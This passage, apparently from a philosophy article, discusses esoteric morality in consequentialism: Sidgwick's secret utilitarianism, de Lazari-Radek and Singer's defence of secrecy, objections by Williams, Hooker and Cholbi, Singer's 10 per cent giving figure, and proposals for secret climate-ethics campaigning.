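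He admitted that this was paradoxical, and thought there were strong utilitarian reasons for most people to keep rejecting it. He concluded that utilitarians should mostly keep quiet about esoteric morality itself. A utilitarian might even want most people to avoid utilitarianism altogether, because they would probably do harm by attempting such vague and complicated calculations.

The example of the woman with a thousand promises shows how differences in people's judgement can create a reason for secrecy. With equal stakes, she lost 82 units by trusting her own judgement and would have gained about 5 by breaking promises only on very strong evidence. Suppose 10 people in a town of 100 can keep to that strict policy, while the other 90 would each lose 82 units by trusting their own judgement, as she did. If the 10 make their exceptions in secret and everyone else keeps every promise, the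 town gains about 50 units. If the town announces that good judges may break promises, and half of the other 90 think they are good judges, it loses about 3,600. If everyone were equally good at spotting exceptions, one rule would suit them all and this reason for secrecy would disappear.

### Government House utilitarianism

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Peter Singer explains the comparison in an interview reprinted on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, Bet On It. In Singer's account, the governors think the people they rule are too simple to know what is best, so the governors bring them up to believe in a few plain rules. The governors break those rules themselves when they think it will do good, and hide this so that everyone else will keep obeying.

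The comparison suggests two objections. One is that treating people like this is wrong, however good the results. Consequentialists reject that objection, because they judge everything by results. The other is that rulers whom nobody can question will probably rule badly, and a consequentialist has to take that seriously.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defended Sidgwick. Their paper also appeared in Polish, as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013). They defend five claims:

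1. Some acts are right only if nobody, or almost nobody, finds out about them.
2. Some people know better than others what it is right to do, or can learn it better.
3. Different moral instructions suit different kinds of people.
4. A consequentialist may have to discourage other people from accepting consequentialism.
5. Philosophers who support esoteric morality perhaps shouldn't do so openly.

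They answer Williams that colonial arrogance is objectionable but isn't essential to the view. In one of their examples, a soldier with two small children admits to deserting, which is punished by life in prison. Only one or two people know, and the general trusts them. The general gives the soldier duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. If soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, so the general's mercy is right only if it stays secret. He can show this mercy without thinking he belongs to a superior class of people.

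Another example is closer to Williams's governors. An officer teaches a chosen few how to break terrorists psychologically and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say they needn't settle whether anyone could be trained to use such methods only when they were justified, because they want to show that secrecy could be right if the facts were favourable. Someone deciding whether to set up such a unit would have to settle whether that training could work.

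### The surgeon

Their hardest case is a standard objection to consequentialism. A surgeon is about to perform a delicate brain operation on a patient who happens to be an ideal donor for four others in the hospital. One needs a heart, one a liver and two a kidney each, and all four will soon die without them. She is confident that she can save her patient. But if he died during the operation, nobody would blame her or suspect anything, and the other four would go home and live more or less normal lives. She knows nothing else about any of the five.

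Critics say that a consequentialist must tell her to kill him, and that this refutes consequentialism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that killing him would be right in these circumstances. They think the killing seems so obviously wrong because it is one of the rare acts that are right only in perfect secrecy. If people knew that doctors might kill one patient to save others, they would be afraid to go to hospital. Doctors who heard that such killings could be right might become more arrogant and kill when it wasn't right. An absolute rule against such killings is therefore justified, and they think it is probably best to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider killing a patient who wants to live.

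In a real hospital, an anaesthetist and several nurses would be watching. Suppose exposure would lead to 1,000 deaths, because frightened people would put off treatment and families would refuse to donate organs. Killing the patient saves three lives on balance if every transplant works, so it does good on average only if the chance of exposure is below 0.3 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, which no surgeon can tell apart from 0.3 per cent, the killing loses on average seven more lives than it saves.

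The defence depends on the claim that people's horror at the killing is useful and not a sign that the killing is wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer tell readers that it is good for them to feel something is wrong with the conclusion. But the horror would be just as useful if the killing were wrong. Their explanation may stop the case from refuting consequentialism, but it gives someone who thinks the surgeon would be a murderer no reason to change her mind.

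### Hooker's demand for public rules

Hooker thinks the principles that make acts right must be fit for everyone to know. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), his reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, he says people must be able to teach moral rules, be guided by them and use them to justify their behaviour to others. He notes that John Rawls, the philosopher now most associated with this requirement, traced it to Kant. De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that the requirement can't be part of the definition of morality, because a person can sensibly ask whether she ought to do something that will have the best results only if nobody finds out.

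Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, gives an argument that doesn't rely on a definition. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that blaming people for following the best decision procedure would do little good. They also think that someone who rightly breaks a useful rule in secret but is found out should sometimes face public hostility, because otherwise people would stop believing in the rule. So the public rules largely determine whom people should blame. Since most people think blame is for wrongdoing, Hooker argues that the same rules also determine which acts are wrong.

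His argument assumes that an act is wrong only if it deserves blame. De Lazari-Radek and Singer treat blaming as a separate act with its own results, so they can say that the surgeon acted rightly even though everyone should condemn her. Hooker showed that they hadn't applied this consistently to guilt, since they had written that people should reproach themselves when they have done wrong. He imagined lying paralysed on his deathbed and realising that he had mostly failed to do the most good, when guilt would only make his last days worse. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) conceded the point in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*.

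Hooker says that someone who picks the sorbet flavour she likes less has acted against her best reasons but hasn't done anything morally wrong. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that she has done something wrong, though not very wrong, because she has brought less pleasure into the world than she could have.

Another dispute concerns a world with one genius and a million people who can follow only very simple rules. Hooker had held that the genius should follow the simple rules too, except to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine him in an army whose rule is to stay at one's post until ordered to retreat, because the other soldiers would run at the first danger if they were allowed any exceptions. The genius correctly sees that resistance is hopeless and escapes. A television reporter asks why he didn't stay. If he explains, other soldiers may start making exceptions and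 the country may fall, so Hooker's own exception for preventing disasters seems to require him to lie.

In 2016 Hooker admitted that demanding the same rules of everyone is less convincing when people differ so much, and said that rule utilitarians had been thinking of people of roughly similar intelligence. Singer and de Lazari-Radek replied that real people aren't that similar, and that Sidgwick may have been right to think they differ enough to justify some secrecy.

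But secrecy requires that some people be better at spotting exceptions, not just more intelligent, and that somebody know who they are. The bail study showed that skilled judges exist but are hard to identify.

### Cholbi's objection

Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, also rejects secret moral theories, but he thinks the usual objections fail. Consequentialists can answer the charge that secrecy is deceptive or elitist by saying that deception and elitism are wrong only when they have bad results. Critics also say it is unfair to hold people to a standard they have never heard of, but consequentialists can avoid this objection by not blaming people for failing to meet it.

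Cholbi's own objection is about evidence. A moral theory brings benefits and burdens to the people who live by it, and it is justified only if those benefits and burdens are justified. People who have given birth, watched a friend die in combat or grown up in a persecuted group know things about those experiences that nobody else can fully work out. So nobody can properly judge a theory without consulting the people who would have to live under it. Their testimony isn't final, because people can be sincere and still mistaken, as Dickens's Scrooge is when he finds ordinary moral demands excessive. Cholbi thinks consequentialists can't dismiss this objection as a moral view they don't share, because it concerns how anyone finds out whether a theory is correct.

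It doesn't obviously follow that the theory has to be public, because an official could ask people how heavy a burden is without telling them which theory she used to impose it. Cholbi replies that the parts of a theory depend on one another, and that someone who relies on people's testimony about their burdens has little excuse for ignoring their opinion of the rest of the theory. This assumes too much, since a doctor who has to ask patients how much a treatment hurts needn't trust their views on how it works.

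Cholbi's argument is stronger as a warning about prediction. People who hide a theory can't ask everyone else whether they could live with it, so they are likely to misjudge how much harm it does. Cholbi objects only to theories that some people shouldn't believe, so his argument doesn't apply to Hare's two levels of moral thinking, because Hare didn't require anyone to be ignorant of utilitarianism.

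### What the secret-keepers have to predict

Sidgwick recommended keeping the theory secret because most people would calculate consequences badly. But anyone who follows his advice has to predict that the secret will hold, and believe that they are one of the better judges of consequences themselves.

In the town of 100 people, the ten good judges gain about 50 units by making secret exceptions. If their doctrine gets out and half of the others copy them, the town loses about 3,700 units. The ten should therefore keep every promise unless the chance of a leak is below about 1.4 per cent. If each of them has a 1 per cent chance of giving the secret away in any year, the chance that it gets out within ten years is 63 per cent. The ten may underestimate this risk, since Tetlock's experts were also overconfident about unlikely events.

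A person may also struggle to tell whether he is one of the ten good judges. Suppose nine of them recognise their own ability, and 27 of the other 90 people wrongly think they have it too. Only a quarter of the people making secret exceptions are then good enough to do so. Together these 36 people lose about 2,200 units, even if nobody finds out. Someone who wants more freedom than the rules allow has a motive to count himself among the better judges.

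Secrecy makes this mistake harder to correct, because a secret-keeper can't consult an outside adviser or the people his act would affect. He can ask only others who know the secret, and they probably think as highly of their own judgement as he does of his. De Lazari-Radek and Singer recognise this danger. They describe colonial administrators who discuss their plans with each other and the imperial government but never with the people they rule, and who persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best. They add that nobles, capitalists and Bolsheviks all found it easy to justify their own privileges. These are only historical illustrations, but they are a good reason to doubt people who say they are wise enough to act in secret.

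De Lazari-Radek and Singer also point out that societies work better with a shared moral code, that children have to learn morality in public, and that most people don't want others to deceive them. They conclude that consequentialists should avoid esoteric morality in most cases.

Singer's interviewer, Joe Walker, said he could think only of noble lies that had gone wrong, such as the early American advice on masks, and asked for one that had succeeded. Singer was sure some existed but couldn't think of one on the spot, and he offered the invasion of Iraq as another failure. These examples are weak evidence against noble lies because, as Walker said, the successful ones may still be secret.

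It is much easier to predict whether some secrets will be kept than others. The general has to hide one decision that very few people know about, while a group that hid a moral theory would have to teach it to new members for generations without any of them giving it away. Sidgwick made little attempt to keep his doctrine secret, since he published it in a book that reached seven editions.

### Singer's 10 per cent

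Singer became famous for arguing that people should give everything they can spare to the global poor. After debating him, Caplan wrote on Bet On It that Singer now seemed to ask for only about 10 per cent of income, and had never explained why. Caplan suspected a noble lie, reasoning that utilitarianism's real demands put people off, so a true utilitarian would have to understate them. He added that this wouldn't be hypocritical, because utilitarianism gives honesty no value of its own. When a reader showed him the 2010 paper, Caplan called it "all but certain" that Singer was only pretending to be moderate.

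De Lazari-Radek and Singer suppose that if moralists told people to give away everything they could spare, many would become cynical and give nothing. Moralists should therefore ask for 10 per cent in public, give more themselves, and privately tell a friend that she ought to give more too, if she is one of the few who would. A moralist who does this secretly holds herself to a stricter standard than the public one, so she has no selfish reason to overrate her own judgement.

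Walker asked Singer whether the 10 per cent figure was an example of esoteric morality. Singer said it was, if asking for 10 per cent raises more money than asking for a higher percentage. But he would tell anyone who questioned the figure that its purpose was to raise the most money, and that they should give more if they were willing. He also said he hadn't endorsed the figure for years. His book *The Life You Can Save* has a table that starts well below 10 per cent for people with modest incomes and rises to a third for very high earners, and he thinks the very wealthy should give more than that.

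Caplan was therefore right that Singer can publicly recommend giving less than he thinks people ought to give. But this is hardly a secret, since Singer published the reasoning and explains it to anyone who asks. The practice may still make his advice less persuasive, because people who know about it can't tell from the figure he recommends how much he thinks they should give.

Whether understating the demand works is a question of fact. Asking people for 10 per cent of their income raises more than asking for half only if more than five times as many comply. Singer and de Lazari-Radek cite a 2009 field study suggesting that mentioning a demanding level of giving as the norm can put donors off and reduce the total. But Walker pointed out that Singer hadn't watered down his call to stop eating meat. Singer answered that giving up meat hadn't been very hard for him, and that any percentage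 for giving is somewhat arbitrary because people can always give a little more or less. He may be right, but he is relying on his own forecast of how the public will react.

### Climate change

Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, propose a secret morality that requires more than its supporters believe people owe. Some philosophers think that one person's emissions make no difference to the harm that climate change does. If so, act consequentialism permits each person's pleasant Sunday drive, even though all such drives together do great harm. Other philosophers dispute the premise, but Voiron and Puumala want a response that would work whether or not it is true, because people who believe their own emissions don't matter have little reason to cut them.

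Voiron and Puumala suggest that a consequentialist could publicly defend principles she doesn't believe in, for example that respect for nature is valuable in itself. She could also exaggerate principles she does believe in, or refrain from criticising other people's mistaken principles when those principles lower emissions. If enough people then drove less and ate less meat, emissions could fall substantially. Voiron and Puumala cite an estimate that such changes, together with home renovation, could cut the average French person's yearly emissions from 10.8 tons to about 8, though the 2050 target is 2 tons.

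Voiron and Puumala think these secrets would be easy to keep, because nobody can tell from the outside whether a person believes the principle she defends. But this means that once people know some campaigners are pretending, they can't tell which ones are sincere. Voiron and Puumala admit that trust in experts would suffer if a philosopher who told everyone to cut emissions were caught taking a holiday flight. They also say that campaigners must never deceive people about facts, and that researchers shouldn't use these methods in their work.

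Exaggerating a principle without misleading people about facts is difficult. Voiron and Puumala give the example of an estimate that the average American's emissions cause the death or great suffering of two future people. They think a campaigner could use this estimate even though an individual's emissions contribute a little, along with everyone else's, to many harms. Someone who hears it will probably believe that two particular people will suffer because of her, which is a belief about what her emissions do and not only about what she owes.

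They also leave each secret consequentialist to judge when the benefits are worth the risk. She has to predict how many strangers will change their habits, whether that will be enough to make a difference, and how people will react if they find out. She could avoid the risk of being found out by telling people openly that large cuts require millions to change, and asking them to join in.
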